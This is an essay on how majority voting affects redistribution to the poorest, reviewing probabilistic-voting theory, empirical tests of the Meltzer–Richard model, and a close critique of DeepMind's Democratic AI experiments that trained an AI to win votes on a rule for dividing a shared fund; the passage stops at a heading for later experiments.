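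In their model, which economists call probabilistic voting, two parties promise taxes and transfers that balance. A voter's wellbeing is v(c), which depends on consumption c, plus a term for everything else about the party in power. The parties know v but not the other term. As far as they can tell, the voter chooses party A with probability

p = F(v(c_A) − v(c_B))

where c_A and c_B are what the voter would consume under each party, and F rises from 0 to 1 as A's offer improves. Koster and colleagues used a logistic curve, one possible shape for F, when they trained an AI to win votes. Each party maximises its expected lead in votes. If everyone votes, this is the same as maximising expected vote share.

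Lindbeck and Weibull prove that in equilibrium both parties promise the same transfers, and that for every group

v′(c) × f = λ

Here v′(c) is the extra wellbeing that someone in the group gets from another dollar, and f is the slope of F at zero, which measures how much a small gain in wellbeing raises the chance of winning that person's vote. (If people in a group differ, the left-hand side is an average over them.) Their product is the number of votes per person a party can expect to gain by giving everyone in the group another dollar. It has to equal the same number, λ, for every group, because otherwise a party could win votes by moving money from one group to another.

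A government would reach the same condition if it set out to maximise

f₁v₁(c₁) + f₂v₂(c₂) + … + fₙvₙ(cₙ)

over all n voters, treating each f as a fixed weight. In effect, a party that maximises votes is therefore maximising a sum of everyone's wellbeing, in which people count for more if their votes respond more readily. If everyone is equally responsive, the weights are equal, and selfish voters and vote-seeking parties produce the same distribution as a utilitarian government would.

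### Who gains and who loses

Unequal weights can make a large difference. Suppose the poor, the middle and the rich are equally numerous, average income is 100, and wellbeing is the logarithm of income. Each group's income after transfers is then proportional to its f. Suppose also that F is logistic and the poor lean towards party A, the rich towards party B, and the middle towards neither.

| Group | Chance of voting for A if both parties offer the same | f | Income after transfers |
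|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 88% | 0.105 | 68 |
| Middle | 50% | 0.250 | 163 |
| Rich | 12% | 0.105 | 68 |

Both parties favour the middle because its members are the swing voters. The poor count for only 42% as much, since party A can nearly rely on their votes and party B has little hope of winning them. Lindbeck and Weibull call such a case an extreme form of Director's law, in which the middle ends up with the highest incomes.

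In this model, the poor end up with 68 whatever their income was before transfers, compared with 100 under an equal split. They gain 48 if they started with 20, but if they started with 75, they lose 7 and help pay for the transfer to the middle.

The most responsive voters aren't always in the middle. In the textbook version that Bellani and Ursprung present, a class has more influence per head when its members hold similar views on issues such as religion and nationalism, because more of them are then close to switching parties. They suggest that the rich may benefit from this because poorer voters have more varied views and stronger party loyalties. But they also report a study of Dutch parties by Zoutman and colleagues (2016), who calculated the weight that each party's policies implicitly gave to different income groups. Every party gave the poor less weight than the middle class but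 more than the rich.

Abstention changes who the swing voters are. Lindbeck and Weibull consider people who vote only if they see a large enough difference between the parties. If the difference has to be large, people with no party leaning usually stay at home, so neither party gains much by courting them. The parties instead favour people who are unsure whether to vote, including fairly loyal supporters. Poor people who lean strongly towards one party can therefore gain influence if they might not turn out, but parties give almost no weight to a group that is almost certain to abstain. Groups that cost more to reach also receive less, which may disadvantage people with no fixed address or bank account.

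Transfers also depend on whether parties want as many votes as possible or only to win. Lindbeck and Weibull found that when the parties are equally popular, the two aims lead to essentially the same condition. When one party is more popular, both parties promise more to its supporters if they are trying to win than if they are trying to maximise votes. Those supporters' votes are more likely to be decisive, because a vote decides an election only if all the other votes are tied, and not counting a supporter of the more popular party brings the rest closer to a tie. If the poorest mostly support the less popular party, they do worse when parties try to win than when parties try to maximise votes.

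### When the poorest are safe in a majority

The poorest are safest when a majority cannot raise its own benefits without also raising theirs. Targeting could help them in principle, since a payment to the poorest alone costs much less than a payment to everyone. But such a payment depends on the goodwill of most voters, who could abolish it without losing anything themselves.

Even an equal transfer may not lift people out of poverty if the majority gains from keeping them poor. Bellani and Ursprung describe a model by Zink (2005) in which the middle class can afford education and the poor cannot, unless redistribution gives them enough money. Everyone receives the same transfer, but skilled workers earn more when there are fewer of them, so a middle-class majority votes for the highest wealth tax that still leaves the poor unable to pay for education.

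When benefits can be targeted, the poorest are better off if winning coalitions change. *Complexities of Majority Voting* (Miller, 2015) points out that different issues usually produce different majorities, which makes it less likely that the same group will always be in the minority. A group outside the current coalition can also break it up by offering one of the partners a better deal, though it may have to accept a small share.

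Rotation is less comforting for people with no savings. Kalandrakis's *On The Centrality of Policy Outcomes in Dynamic Majoritarian Bargaining Games* (2001) models three legislators who divide a new dollar each session. A randomly chosen legislator makes a proposal, and if it fails, the previous division stands. Ali and colleagues cite later work by Kalandrakis as showing that this kind of bargaining can let the current proposer take everything. Each legislator can then expect a third of the money in the long run, but has about a 13% chance of never being the proposer in a given run of five sessions. Unlike a rich group, a destitute one could not live through those sessions on its savings.

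A majority can also leave the poorest out when they cannot vote. Bellani and Ursprung cite Magni-Berton's (2014) argument that when poor immigrants receive transfers but have no vote, their arrival spreads the revenue over more people without changing the median voter's income. In the five-person example with a linear tax, the winning rate was 20% and the transfer was 1.28. Adding a sixth person who earns nothing and cannot vote lowers the mean income from 8 to 6.67, while the decisive voter still earns 6. The winning tax rate falls to about 9% and the transfer to 0.55.

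Voting alone is not always enough. In the probabilistic example, every poor person votes, but the parties still give the poor less than half of what they give the middle. The poor would get more if more of them were willing to change parties over money.

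## What elected governments actually do for the poor

In theory a majority could share with the poorest, ignore them or take from them, so the record of real democracies matters. The most testable prediction comes from the Meltzer–Richard model, in which a government redistributes more the further the median income is below the mean. Economists have tested this for four decades and found patchy support. Rich democracies transfer a lot of money to the poorest people, but countries with similar inequality before tax can have very different levels of inequality after it.

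The prediction is about the gap between mean and median income. This gap can shrink while incomes become more unequal, for example when the poorest people get poorer. A test that uses a general measure of inequality can therefore fail to support the model even if the model is right. The most common measure is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 100, when one person has all of it.

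### Tests within the United States

Meltzer and Richard tested their own model in 1983, using about forty years of American data. Over that period, the share of total income that government redistributed rose from 12% to 22%. Both cash redistribution and spending on services such as education and health care rose and fell with the ratio of mean to median income. This fits the model, but one country's history is weak evidence, because many other things changed over the same period.

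Comparing states gives more cases. *Does the median voter model explain the size of government?* (1998) adapted the model to state governments and found little evidence for it in data from 1979 to 1991, under several specifications and estimation techniques. The model may be hard to test on states, though, because the federal government does much of the redistributing and people who dislike a state's taxes can move to another state.

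The source of the inequality may also matter. *Inequality and the size of US state government* (Luo, 2021) separates earnings from capital income, such as dividends and rent. More unequal capital income went with lower state taxes, but the effect was small. A rise of one standard deviation in capital-income inequality went with a fall in tax revenue of 0.14% of the state's economy. Luo's explanation is that capital income is hard to tax, so the median voter has less to gain from higher taxes when the rich live on capital. After allowing for the effect of capital income, Luo found the predicted link between unequal earnings and bigger government, but only in some states.

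### Tests across countries

Early comparisons of countries mostly went against the model. *Growth, Income Distribution, and Democracy* (Perotti, 1996) found no significant relationship between the middle class's share of income and the marginal tax rate, even among democracies. Of the types of public spending it examined, only social security and welfare were significantly higher in more unequal democracies.

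Milanovic (2000), in *The median-voter hypothesis, income inequality, and income redistribution*, objected that such tests measured the wrong things. They used incomes after taxes and transfers to explain votes about taxes and transfers, although people presumably vote based on their incomes beforehand. They also measured the size of the budget rather than who gained from it. A country with high taxes can redistribute very little if it returns the money to the people who paid it.

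Milanovic used household surveys from 24 countries, nearly all democracies, with 79 observations between 1967 and 1997. For each observation, he ranked people by market income (income before taxes and transfers) and calculated how much redistribution changed each group's share. On average, redistribution lowered the Gini coefficient from 46 to 32. The poorest tenth received 0.3% of market income but 6% of income after taxes and cash transfers.

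More unequal countries redistributed more. Where the poorer half's share of market income was one percentage point lower, redistribution raised their share by about one point more, which cancelled out the difference. Much of this came from pensions, since many retired people have almost no market income. When Milanovic counted public pensions as market income, redistribution made up for only about 70% of the difference.

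The results for the middle fit the model less well, because the model assumes that the median voter chooses the tax to gain from it. People in the fifth tenth of the income distribution lost 3.6% of their income through taxes and cash transfers, and those in the sixth tenth lost almost 10%. They may still have gained overall, because taxes also pay for schools and hospitals, which these figures leave out. But when pensions are excluded, there was little sign that the middle gained more where it started poorer. Milanovic suggests that people on middle incomes may support benefits for the poor as insurance in case they lose their own jobs.

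Later tests have not settled the matter. *Income Inequality, Redistribution and Poverty*, a working paper that uses 110 observations from the same family of surveys, found no support for the idea that more unequal countries reduce inequality by a larger proportion. Boskin, Elnahal and Zhang (2024), in *The Effect of Inequality on Redistribution*, found more support for the median voter model. In their results, redistribution offsets changes in market income most for the middle fifth of the population, not for the poorest. The middle also tended to benefit when other groups' market incomes changed, which they attribute to a "greedy median voter".

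The most favourable results also have a statistical problem. Researchers usually measure redistribution as market inequality, meaning inequality before taxes and transfers, minus inequality after them, so market inequality appears on both sides of the comparison. If a survey overstates a country's market inequality by three points, it overstates redistribution by three points too, and such errors make the two look correlated. *Income Redistribution Around the Globe* (Enami and Lustig, 2025) used a different measure of initial inequality to avoid this bias. In 77 countries, mostly with low or middle incomes, it found more redistribution where middle incomes were closer to top incomes, which is roughly the opposite of the prediction. Redistribution can also raise market inequality, because people with generous state pensions have less reason to save or keep working, so their market incomes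 fall.

### When poorer people gain the vote

The model also predicts that giving poorer people the vote brings at least as much redistribution as before, whatever the shape of the income distribution. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues tested this in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (2013), using data on 184 countries from 1960 to 2010. Becoming a democracy raised tax revenue as a share of the economy by about 16% in the long run, for example from 20% to about 23%. But they found no robust effect on inequality, and they suggest several reasons why. Landowners and other elites may keep control by other means, such as lobbying or influence over local police. The middle class may direct the money to itself. Democracy may also open up jobs and businesses to people who had been shut out, as happened in South Africa, and some of them then get much richer than others. Inequality data are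 also of lower quality than tax data, so a modest effect could be hard to detect.

*Democracy, Redistribution, and Inequality* (Chapman, 2026), a study of the English Poor Law, gives the model better support. Elected local councils paid relief to the poor, but landowners could control the spending until an 1894 reform gave voters equal numbers of votes, introduced the secret ballot, and removed unelected magistrates from the councils. The study compares spending from 1884 to 1905 and finds that, after the reform, relief rose more in places with higher income inequality and less where landed elites held political power. This seems stronger evidence than most comparisons between countries, because one reform changed the rules for the same programme everywhere. But the reform removed a very unequal voting system, and small changes in a modern electorate could have a much weaker effect.

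### Influence that follows income

Puzzlingly, the United States redistributes less than European countries that are more equal before tax. One possible reason is that money buys influence, so the decisive voter is richer than the median voter.

In *One Dollar, One Vote*, Karabarbounis (2010) tested this using data from 14 rich countries between 1975 and 2001. He divided the earnings of workers at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles by mean earnings, and compared the three ratios with social spending about three years later. He looked at changes within each country, which removes the effect of anything that stays the same in that country, such as its legal system. A typical country in the sample spent 21.2% of its GDP on social programmes. The table shows how a 10% rise in each ratio would change that figure.

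| Whose earnings rise by 10% relative to the mean | Change in social spending, in percentage points of GDP |
|---|---|
| 10th percentile | +2.1 |
| Median | −3.1 |
| 90th percentile | −2.3 |

Meltzer and Richard predicted the median result. It appears only when the analysis includes the other two ratios, which may be why earlier studies missed it. The other results suggest that when a group gets richer, policy moves towards what that group wants. If the earnings of the poorest fall further behind, social spending falls as well.

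A single measure of inequality can hide large differences in pay. In the early 1980s, Sweden and the United States had almost identical Gini coefficients for market income, at 46.3 and 46.4. But an American worker at the 90th percentile earned 3.79 times as much as one at the 10th, compared with 2.05 times in Sweden.

Karabarbounis also shows that richer people take part in politics more, which would explain why their influence grows with their income. Hollenbach and Silva (2019) found supporting evidence in Brazil, where more unequal municipalities collect less property tax. They argue that wealthy people can weaken tax collection even when voters want higher rates, for example by corrupting local officials.

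The weak point is inferring influence from a pattern in spending. The sample is small, and the median result loses statistical significance in some robustness checks. Something other than money could also produce the result for the poor. Voters in the middle might be more generous to poor people whose lives resemble their own.

### Whether the middle is closer to the poor or the rich

Lupu and Pontusson (2011) argue in *The Structure of Inequality and the Politics of Redistribution* that middle-income voters sympathise with people who live near them, use the same schools and belong to the same families. In their account, these voters support redistribution when the poor are close to them in income and the rich are far away. General altruism would instead make them more generous as the poor became poorer.

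To test this, they compared workers' median earnings with earnings at the 90th and 10th percentiles in 15 to 18 rich democracies from 1969 to 2004. Redistribution was higher, and left-wing parties were more likely to be in government, where the gap above the median was large and the gap below it was small.

These findings mostly agree with those of Karabarbounis. Both imply that social spending rises when the poor catch up with the middle, and when the middle falls behind everyone else. They disagree about what happens when the rich get richer relative to everyone else and the other ratios stay the same. Redistribution should then rise if sympathy with the poor drives it, and fall if influence follows income. The two studies found opposite effects in similar earnings data, so neither explanation looks secure on this point. Enami and Lustig's result also counts against Lupu and Pontusson's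 theory, although that theory is about rich countries and may not apply to poorer ones.

On either account, the poorest do badly when their incomes are far below the middle. Narrowing that gap could also give people on middle incomes a selfish reason to support help for the poor, because they would be more likely to become poor themselves.

### Electoral systems

Iversen and Soskice argued in 2006 that voting rules affect which groups can form a coalition. Suppose the poor, the middle and the rich are each too few to win alone. Under a majoritarian system, middle-income voters must choose between a centre-left party and a centre-right one, and neither can fully commit to what it will do in office. If the centre-left party breaks its promises, it might tax the middle to help the poor. If the centre-right party breaks its promises, the middle gets no redistribution but doesn't pay for any either,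 so the centre-right is the safer choice for middle-income voters.

Under proportional representation, the middle class can have its own party. That party can join a coalition with the party of the poor, on condition that the rich pay and both groups share the money. Iversen and Soskice found that countries with proportional representation redistributed more and had centre-left governments more often.

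Their model assumes that the middle never agrees to tax itself for the benefit of the poor. Milanovic's figures make this doubtful, at least for cash, since people in the middle usually paid more than they received. The effect of electoral rules is also difficult to isolate because countries rarely change them. Countries with proportional representation may redistribute more for other reasons, such as more trust or different beliefs about fairness. Karabarbounis found that allowing for electoral rules made no significant difference to how social spending responded to inequality. That does not rule out a permanent difference in the level of spending, which the theory is mainly about.

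### Hope of moving up, and misjudged inequality

Some people with below-average incomes may vote against redistribution because they expect to do better later. The economists Roland Bénabou and Efe Ok showed in 2001 that this can be rational for a majority, even when nobody is too optimistic.

Take five families with incomes of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 20, whose mean is 8. Their children will have the same five incomes, but luck will partly decide who gets which. The children's expected incomes, from the poorest family to the richest, could be 4, 7, 9, 9.5 and 10.5. These also average 8, so the expectations are consistent. The three richest families all expect their children to be above the mean, including the family on 6, which is below it today. If families care only about their children's expected incomes, these three of the five will oppose a tax that lasts for a generation.

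The same uncertainty gives people a reason to want insurance. The children of the family on 6 might do very badly, and a transfer would protect them. Bénabou and Ok's own first look at American data suggested that the desire for insurance probably outweighed the hope of moving up. The explanation also depends on a policy lasting long enough for people's positions to change, so it hardly applies to a payment made tomorrow.

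Voters may also misjudge how unequal incomes are now. *Inequality and redistributive preferences* (2026) examined 88 countries from 1990 to 2018 and found that how much redistribution people want depends on how much inequality they perceive, not how much there is. If so, a rise in inequality that people don't notice may not change how they vote. But people who already favour redistribution may be quicker to describe their country as unequal, which could explain some of the link. And this evidence is about attitudes, which governments may not act on.

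### Ethnic and racial division

Voters may be less willing to pay for benefits when they think the money will go to a different ethnic group. The economists Alberto Alesina and Edward Glaeser showed that social spending varies with a country's ethnic, linguistic and religious division. They argued that where many of the poor belong to minorities, the majority "can be roused against transferring money to people who are different from themselves".

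Lupu and Pontusson describe Erzo Luttmer's more detailed evidence from the United States. People who lived near many welfare recipients were on average less supportive of welfare, but both white and black respondents were more supportive when the recipients nearby were of their own race. This loyalty was equally strong among people with high and low incomes, so self-interest is unlikely to explain it.

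The evidence from other countries is less consistent. Enami and Lustig found more redistribution in ethnically diverse countries. One possible reason is that measures of diversity cover the number and size of groups, but not which groups are poor. A country with five groups spread evenly across the income distribution might have much less resistance to redistribution than one with two groups, one of them poor. Karabarbounis, however, found that inequality led to more redistribution in less divided societies, which fits the original argument.

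This explanation is the most directly relevant to persistent minorities. A poor group that visibly differs from the majority cannot rely on the sympathy that might protect other poor people, and may be outvoted on other issues for the same reason.

### Turnout and responsiveness

Poor people take part in politics less. In the Meltzer–Richard model this makes the decisive voter richer, but the effect on policy may be small. Karabarbounis estimated that raising turnout by 10% would only slightly strengthen the link between the earnings of the poor and social spending. In *Democratic redistribution and rule of the majority*, Corneo and Neher (2015) found that unequal participation did not significantly help to explain why some democracies depart from what the majority wants. The English Poor Law study found a much larger effect, but it came from a system that gave some people extra votes, not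 from low turnout among the poor.

Governments may also respond less to poor people who do vote. *Whose Preferences Matter for Redistribution* (Maréchal, Cohn and colleagues, 2023) summarises the best-known evidence, a study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They compared American policy with the stated preferences of people at the 50th and 90th percentiles of income. The two groups agreed on many issues, but policy was more closely related to what the richer group wanted. Researchers have looked for similar patterns in the Netherlands, Germany and Norway. In Norway, policy was related to the preferences of both rich and poor people.

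One criticism is that survey answers are a poor guide to people's interests. In *The Democratic State and Redistribution*, Elkjær and Iversen (2022) point out that someone can know little about a policy and still vote for a party that serves their class well. A government could then ignore many of the opinions poor people report and still give them much of what they need. It's also hard to tell whether a government adopted a policy because rich people wanted it or for reasons that rich people also found convincing.

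Politicians' own preferences may also keep redistribution from increasing, even when the public favours it. Márquez Romo and Marcos-Marné examine this possibility in *Rising inequality undermines policy-makers’ support for redistribution in Latin America*.

### The case that majorities get roughly what they ask for

The puzzle may be smaller than these explanations imply. The standard tests treat the person with the median income as the median voter. But people's views on redistribution also depend on their ideas about fairness, identity and incentives, so the person with the median income may not hold the median opinion.

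Corneo and Neher avoided the problem by using surveys that asked people to place themselves on a scale from 1, "Incomes should be made more equal", to 10, "We need larger income differences as incentives". They counted an answer of 5 or 6 as satisfaction with the present amount of redistribution. By this measure, the median respondent was satisfied in 94 of 163 surveys in democracies, or 58%, compared with 39% of surveys in other countries. In the other 69 surveys in democracies, the median respondent wanted larger income differences in 43 and smaller ones in 26, so governments more often redistributed too much for the median respondent than too little.

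The method is rather favorable to governments, because someone with no opinion might also choose 5 or 6, and people may come to accept whatever their country already does. Even where the median respondent was satisfied, many others were not. A quarter of the individual respondents in democracies chose 1 or 10.

To explain the mismatches, Corneo and Neher looked at how elections combine issues. A voter cannot choose one party's tax policy and another party's policy on religion. If values matter in an election, parties compete for people with moderate views on values, and redistribution moves towards what those people want. The data fit this pattern.

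Elkjær and Iversen looked at incomes instead of opinions, in 17 rich democracies between 1980 and 2019. Before taxes and transfers, the bottom fifth's share of income fell by 19% on average, while the top 1%'s share rose by 36%. But after taxes and transfers, the incomes of the middle fifth largely kept up with economic growth, and so did those of the bottom fifth, which the researchers had not expected. The United States was a large exception. The bottom fifth's share of income before tax halved there, from 3.8% to 1.9%, and even after redistribution, the incomes of the poor and the middle grew far more slowly than the economy. Keeping up with growth is a modest standard, and these calculations include public goods such as roads, which a poor family can't use to buy food. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the view that the rich have taken control of democracies in general.

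Maréchal and colleagues compared survey answers from almost 238,000 people in 93 countries with how much taxes and transfers reduced inequality. They ranked people by income, education and social class, and found that the preferences of the bottom 5% best predicted redistribution. The preferences of the middle and top 5% added no predictive power. When asked to guess the result, leading economists and ordinary citizens mostly expected the middle or the top to matter most.

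This doesn't show that the poor are getting what they want. Suppose the poor in every country want inequality reduced by ten points more than their government reduces it. Their preferences would still predict perfectly which countries redistribute most. The pattern also holds in countries that are not democracies, so votes are unlikely to be the whole cause. Living with a generous welfare state might also lead poor people to support one.

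### What an AI trained on votes would reproduce

Some of these explanations concern how people vote, while others concern what happens to the votes. An AI trained to win votes would automatically pick up the influences of the first kind, because it adjusts its proposals to whatever makes people more likely to say yes. Those of the second kind would matter only if the training procedure recreated them.

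| Explanation | When an AI trained on votes would reproduce it |
|---|---|
| Hope of moving up | Voters expect the policy to last long enough for their own position to change |
| Misjudged inequality | Voters judge by their impressions and do not see the real distribution |
| Distance between the middle and the poor | Voters know or can guess how the recipients live |
| Ethnic and racial division | Voters know or can guess which group would benefit |
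| Influence that follows income | Richer people supply more of the votes, or choose which proposals the AI may make |
| Electoral systems | Parties or coalitions stand between the voters and the policy |
| Combined issues | People vote on a whole package or a whole system, not on redistribution alone |
| Unequal turnout | The poorest are missing from the sample or answer less often |

The division is imperfect. Wealthy people can pay for campaigns that change what others believe, and those beliefs would reach the AI even through an honest and representative vote. Hiding recipients' identities could stop ethnic loyalties from affecting a vote, but it might also remove the sympathy that leads middle-income people to support the poor.

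A developer has more control over the sample than a government has over its electorate. The developer can recruit poor people in proportion to their numbers, pay them to take part and ask about one policy at a time. But the AI wouldn't necessarily redistribute more than elected governments do. In the surveys that Corneo and Neher used, majorities that disagreed with their government usually wanted less equality, so counting everyone's vote accurately could leave the poorest with less.

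## An AI trained to win votes: the Democratic AI experiments

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), researchers at Google DeepMind trained an AI to design a rule for dividing a shared fund that would win people's votes, and then let people vote on the results. The AI's rule favoured the poorer players and beat three standard rules overall. But the minority in these experiments was always the single richest player, who could hurt everyone else by refusing to contribute, a power that poor minorities rarely have.

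### The investment game

Groups of four people, recruited online in the UK and the US, played a game for real money. In each round, every player received coins and decided how many to keep and how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among the players. One randomly chosen person, the head player, received 10 coins a round. The other three, the tail players, all received the same amount, which was 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins depending on the group. These amounts stayed fixed throughout the game.

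Koster and colleagues used three standard rules as rivals for the AI:

- Strict egalitarian: everyone gets an equal share of the fund. A player who puts in a coin gets only 0.4 of a coin back, so a selfish player contributes nothing.
- Libertarian: everyone gets back 1.6 times what they put in. Contributing always pays, but the head player stays far ahead.
- Liberal egalitarian: each player's share depends on the fraction of their endowment that they contributed. Someone who puts in 2 coins out of 2 gets as much as someone who puts in 10 out of 10.

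The liberal egalitarian rule can leave the head player worse off. If all four players contribute everything, each gets a quarter of the fund. When the tail players have 2 coins each, that quarter is only 6.4 coins, less than the 10 the head player could have kept. The head player gains from full contribution only if the tail players have more than 5 coins each. Consistent with this, head players in an early experiment contributed less under this rule when the tail players were poorer.

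Unlike people taxed by a government, players could keep all their coins under any rule, so nobody had to end a round with less than their endowment.

### How the AI learned to win votes

Training an AI against people would have taken far too many games, so the researchers built simulated players. They trained neural networks on 4,809 ten-round pilot games to predict how many coins a person would contribute next.

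The simulated players also needed a way to vote. In the pilots, votes depended most on how much people received from the fund relative to their endowment. The researchers therefore set the probability of voting for rule A over rule B at

p = 1/(1 + e^(−1.4(R_A − R_B)))

where R_A is the voter's payout under rule A divided by their endowment, added up over ten rounds. For example, a player with 10 coins a round who gets 5 coins back each time has an R of 5. This is a form of the probabilistic voting that economists use to model elections.

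The AI was a neural network that took the players' endowments and contributions in the current round as input and set each player's share of the fund. During training it competed with the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament among the standard rules and mixtures of them. The researchers adjusted the network to raise the sum of the four players' probabilities of voting for it, averaged over many simulated games, which is equivalent to maximising its expected vote share.

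Finally, new groups of people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted for the one they wanted to play again. The paper calls this a majoritarian election, but a rule's chance of being replayed equalled its share of the group's votes, so a player outvoted three to one still had a 25% chance of getting their way.

### The results

The AI's rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one because it rewards people for the fraction of their endowment they contribute. The main difference is that it pays almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half of theirs. This encouraged people to contribute, and the rule produced high total earnings with fairly low inequality.

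The table shows the percentage of votes for the AI's rule against each rival, calculated from the counts in Koster and colleagues' preprint. The last column is for a second AI that they trained with a different kind of simulated player.

| Coins per tail player | Strict egalitarian | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian | Second AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.8 | 62.2 | 43.5 | 55.4 |
| 4 | 70.3 | 66.7 | 51.8 | 51.4 |
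| 6 | 62.8 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 66.7 |
| 8 | 68.8 | 57.5 | 51.1 | 64.5 |
| 10 | 70.7 | 59.8 | 64.5 | 48.0 |
| All groups | 66.1 | 60.8 | 53.8 | 57.2 |

Some of these figures differ from the published ones, though not enough to change which rule won overall. Both the preprint and the journal version report overall shares of 66.2%, 60.8% and 54.5% against the three standard rules. The first is probably a rounding error, but the third seems to be a counting error. Both versions report 951 votes out of 1,744, while the counts for the five endowments add up to 951 out of 1,768, or 53.8%. The larger total is more likely to be right because only it is consistent with the 4,776 people who took part in the first three experiments. Both versions also put the AI's range against the strict egalitarian rule at 56.0% to 67.0%, whereas the counts give 56.8% to 70.7%.

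The way the paper groups its results matters more. The journal version combines the two most unequal conditions and reports that the AI's rule got 47.4% of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule, with no reliable difference. Separately, the AI's rule got 51.8% when tail players had 4 coins and 43.5% when they had 2, so it lost where inequality was greatest. If all the votes were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. But the four players in a group shared the same games, so the evidence is weaker than this suggests. The journal version's test was also one-tailed, so it could detect a win for the AI but not a loss. The simulated voters had predicted that the AI's rule would narrowly win in the most unequal condition, with 51.3%.

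Koster and colleagues also tested whether people could do better than the AI. They recruited 61 former players to divide the fund by hand, trained each for up to an hour, and paid them £2 for every vote they won. Tail players had 4 coins in these games. The AI's rule won again, with 62.4% of the votes in the journal version and 63.3% in the preprint. The referees were less willing than the AI to give the head player a low payout, and they gave too little reward to tail players who contributed most of their coins. The comparison was rather uneven, since the referees had only a few practice games and the AI had about five million. Still, the AI that was trained to win votes treated the poorer players better than people with the same goal did.

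### A rule that neglected the rich player

Koster and colleagues trained a second AI with simulated players who were rational instead of humanlike, to find out whether training required human data. These players adjusted their contributions in each round towards whatever earned them more, but voted by the same formula as before.

When endowments were unequal, this AI paid little to the head player and most of the fund to the three tail players, which could be expected to win three votes and lose one. When people played under this rule, the head player soon stopped contributing and the fund shrank, leaving even the tail players worse off. Of 736 people who tried both rules, 57.2% preferred the original.

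The two AIs had the same objective, so the objective alone didn't protect the rich player. The original AI treated the rich player better because its simulated players reacted to low payouts more like real people do.

Koster and colleagues conclude that people prefer neither an equal division nor a policy that serves only the poorer majority. The votes in the most unequal groups make this conclusion look less certain. The head player had the most to withhold in those groups, yet the original rule got only 55.4% of the vote when tail players had 2 coins and 51.4% when they had 4. So an AI could neglect the minority, shrink the fund and still win nearly half the votes.

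### Minorities with nothing to withdraw

By threatening to stop contributing, a player can secure at most what the libertarian rule would pay them, which is 1.6 times their contribution. Someone who contributes c coins adds 1.6c to the fund. If their payout is y, and they stop contributing when the others exclude them, the others gain y − 1.6c in total. Excluding them therefore hurts the others only if y is less than 1.6c.

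The next table applies this to the liberal egalitarian rule. One group has only one rich player, and the other has only one poor player. In both groups, everyone contributes everything until the group excludes that player.

| Endowments | Player excluded | Payout to each player before | Payout to each of the others after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | The one with 10 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| 10, 9, 8, 3 | The one with 3 | 12.0 | 14.4 |

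Excluding the rich player halves each remaining player's payout, while excluding the poor player raises it by a fifth. A selfish majority would keep the rich player and exclude the poor one.

Someone with nothing to contribute has no protection of this kind, because everything they receive comes at the others' expense. Many of the poorest people in a real economy are in this position, including some who are too old or too ill to work. The Meltzer–Richard model has the same asymmetry, because only people who work can restrain the tax rate by working less.

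### Which votes are worth winning

The AI might still protect a lone poor player if a small enough payout would win that player's vote, but two calculations suggest this protection is unreliable. Both follow from the voting formula, though Koster and colleagues do not make them.

First, the formula divides payouts by endowments, so one extra coin raises R by 0.5 for a player with an endowment of 2, but by only 0.1 for a player with 10. If both are undecided, the coin does five times as much to win the poorer player's vote. This seems good for the poor, and it helps to explain why the AI's rule was generous to the tail players.

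The second concerns voters who are almost certain to vote against the AI's rule. A small change in R changes p, the probability of a yes vote, by 1.4 × p × (1 − p) per unit of R. For an undecided voter, p is 0.5 and this rate is 0.35. For a voter whose R is 3 units lower under the AI's rule than under its rival, p is about 0.015 and the rate is about 0.02, or 17 times smaller. How the AI treats that voter therefore barely affects its score. The same is true of a voter whose R is 3 units higher under the AI's rule.

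A deficit of 3 units is not extreme. The player with 10 coins reaches it by getting 3 coins a round less than under the rival rule, and a player with 2 coins reaches it by getting only 0.6 coins less. Because the difference is divided by the player's endowment, a small change in coins can win or lose a poor player's vote.

Suppose three players have endowments of 10 and one has 2, and the fund is 40 coins a round, whatever anyone contributes. The rival rule pays each player 10. The table compares three proposals using the same voting formula.

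| Proposal | Payout to each richer player | Payout to the poor player | Expected vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 10.00 | 10.0 | 50% |
| A little extra for the poor player | 9.87 | 10.4 | 58% |
| Nothing for the poor player | 13.33 | 0 | 74% |

Giving the poor player slightly more almost guarantees their vote, and takes so little from the others that an expected 45% of them would still vote yes. But an AI can do much better by giving up on the poor player and winning the other three votes.

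The AI wouldn't necessarily find this solution. If it started from the equal split and improved it in small steps, it would move towards the second proposal, because at first giving a coin to the poor player gains the most votes. If it started by giving the poor player 8 coins, it would already have lost that player's vote, and small improvements would lead it to take those coins away too. How the poorest player fared could depend on where training happened to start.

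The network treats players with the same endowment and contribution identically, which would limit such exclusion because it can't exclude just one of them. It can still single out a player whose endowment is different, such as the lone poor player.

Real votes also followed the formula only loosely. In the main experiments, relative payouts helped to predict votes in the contests with all four rivals. When the rival was the libertarian or the liberal egalitarian rule, the number of coins a player received also mattered, and by the reported test statistics it was the better predictor. The true advantage of the poorer voters was therefore probably less than five to one. Koster and colleagues obtained similar rules when they replaced the slope of 1.4 with a wide range of other values, though only for groups with one rich player.

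There was little sign that sympathy protected a lone poor player where voters' self-interest didn't. In a questionnaire after the vote, players said which referee was fairer, which was better for everyone, and which was better for them personally. The last answer was by far the best predictor of how they had voted.

### Only rich minorities

In the main experiments, three of the four players always had equal endowments, and the fourth had at least as much. No player was poorer than the median voter, so the design could not show whether a vote-seeking AI neglects people below the median.

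The pilot experiments did include such people. In 300 of the 4,809 games the endowments were 10, 9, 8 and 3, and in another 324 they were 10, 8, 5 and 3. The researchers used these games to train the simulated players, but when they trained the AI and tested it on people, they always used one head player and three equal tail players.

Koster and colleagues chose these endowments to reflect societies where the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged. This is a fair reason to include several poorer players, but a weaker reason to make them all equally poor.

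In the preprint, the researchers say there are "no straightforward solutions" to the risk of majority tyranny, and they mention added protections for minorities without endorsing them. They also stress that they are not proposing government by AI. They see the method as a way to discover policies, which elected representatives would then adopt or reject.

### Later experiments

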